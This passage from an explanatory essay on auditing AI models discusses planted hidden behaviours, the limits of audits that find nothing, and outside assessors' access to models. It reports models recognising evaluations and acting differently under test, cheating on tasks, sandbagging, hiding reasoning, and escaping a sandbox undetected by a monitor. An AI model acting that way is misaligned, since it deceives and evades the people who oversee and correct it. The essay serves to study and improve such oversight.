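Results also varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. One model was selectively hostile to AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a tool that lists features in the activations, and 15 with the best text tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the investigator find this. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at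 Anthropic, and the investigator found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

Access may still matter despite these results. The most successful tools don't need activations, but they need control over the raw text the model receives, including the parts that mark who is speaking, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. The investigator was also a fairly small model, and a stronger one might make better use of internal evidence.

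### One planted fact and a complete summary

An auditing game has a much narrower goal than a strongest summary. If the strongest summary doesn't entail G → ¬A, an auditor knows that the theory doesn't either. Finding a planted loyalty to Russia, however, doesn't tell an investigator whether the model also discriminates against G. Sheshadri and colleagues left the original model's own quirks in place, so an investigator could discover a real problem that wasn't planted and get no credit for it.

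The scoring depends on somebody knowing the answer. The investigator isn't penalised for nine wrong predictions if the tenth is right, but in a real audit nobody knows which prediction is right, so someone has to check all ten. If an investigator finds a behaviour in one run out of 16 on average, 16 independent runs have about a 64% chance of finding it at least once, but they produce 160 predictions to check. This could still be worthwhile, because Sheshadri and colleagues found it easier to verify a hypothesis than to come up with one.

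An audit that finds nothing provides only weak reassurance. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a behaviour of this kind, and that she can recognise a correct prediction. If her method would find the behaviour 58% of the time, finding nothing lowers her estimate to about 4.5%. If it would find the behaviour 22.2% of the time, the average for the hardest models, her estimate falls only to about 8%. Both figures assume that the behaviours she suspects are like the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours which emerge more diffusely in training may be harder to find.

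### Models that recognise a test

On 2 December 2026, AISI published evidence that several properties auditors rely on are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

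A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 used internal readouts to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice, and a judge model found them in 43% of transcripts. For three earlier models the figures were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic reports little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because an auditor can't correct her results without knowing the direction and size of the effect.

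A test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it a correct or an incorrect objective shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions.

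One small experiment seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. But the line is also a hint about what the test measures, so the result may still fit Hsu and Arnesen's explanation. It comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

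As a check, an auditor can use the same method to run each case with and without a statement of its purpose and report how far the results differ. A large difference means that her summary describes how the model behaves under test. A small difference is less informative, because the model may recognise the test even without the statement.

Reading a model's written reasoning is a partial remedy, but models increasingly don't need to write it down. 凤凰网 reports that, without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Models have also become better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

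AISI also tested whether models could escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that some of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they had expected.

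### What outsiders may inspect

The terms of OpenAI's pilot for outside assessors show what access an auditor can now negotiate. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December 2026, its staff may question a handful of models on OpenAI's premises, including at least one that the company uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They may also review selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and OpenAI's documents arguing that a model is safe. They may use some of their own tools. The published terms don't mention weights or activations.

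OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. It can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings. Transluce takes no payment. It will publish which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. This disclosure is valuable because it lets readers see where the assessors couldn't look.

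The case for wider access is strongest where a model's answers can't contain the evidence. Text alone didn't identify sandbagging models, and Anthropic's 43% figure couldn't have come from answers, because it includes awareness that a model may never put into words. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison also needed records of how models behave in real use. An outsider who can only run tests can't measure how behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in real use, however good her tools are.

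Companies object that such access brings a risk of theft and tampering, which grows with every extra person who has access to unreleased models. They could also cite AuditBench, whose investigator did best without activations, as some evidence that sharing activations is not yet worth the risk. That argument doesn't apply to control over the raw text or to records of real use, since assessors can learn a good deal from these without exposing the weights. Records of real use contain users' conversations, so a company would have to protect users' privacy, for instance by letting assessors run agreed analyses on its own computers.
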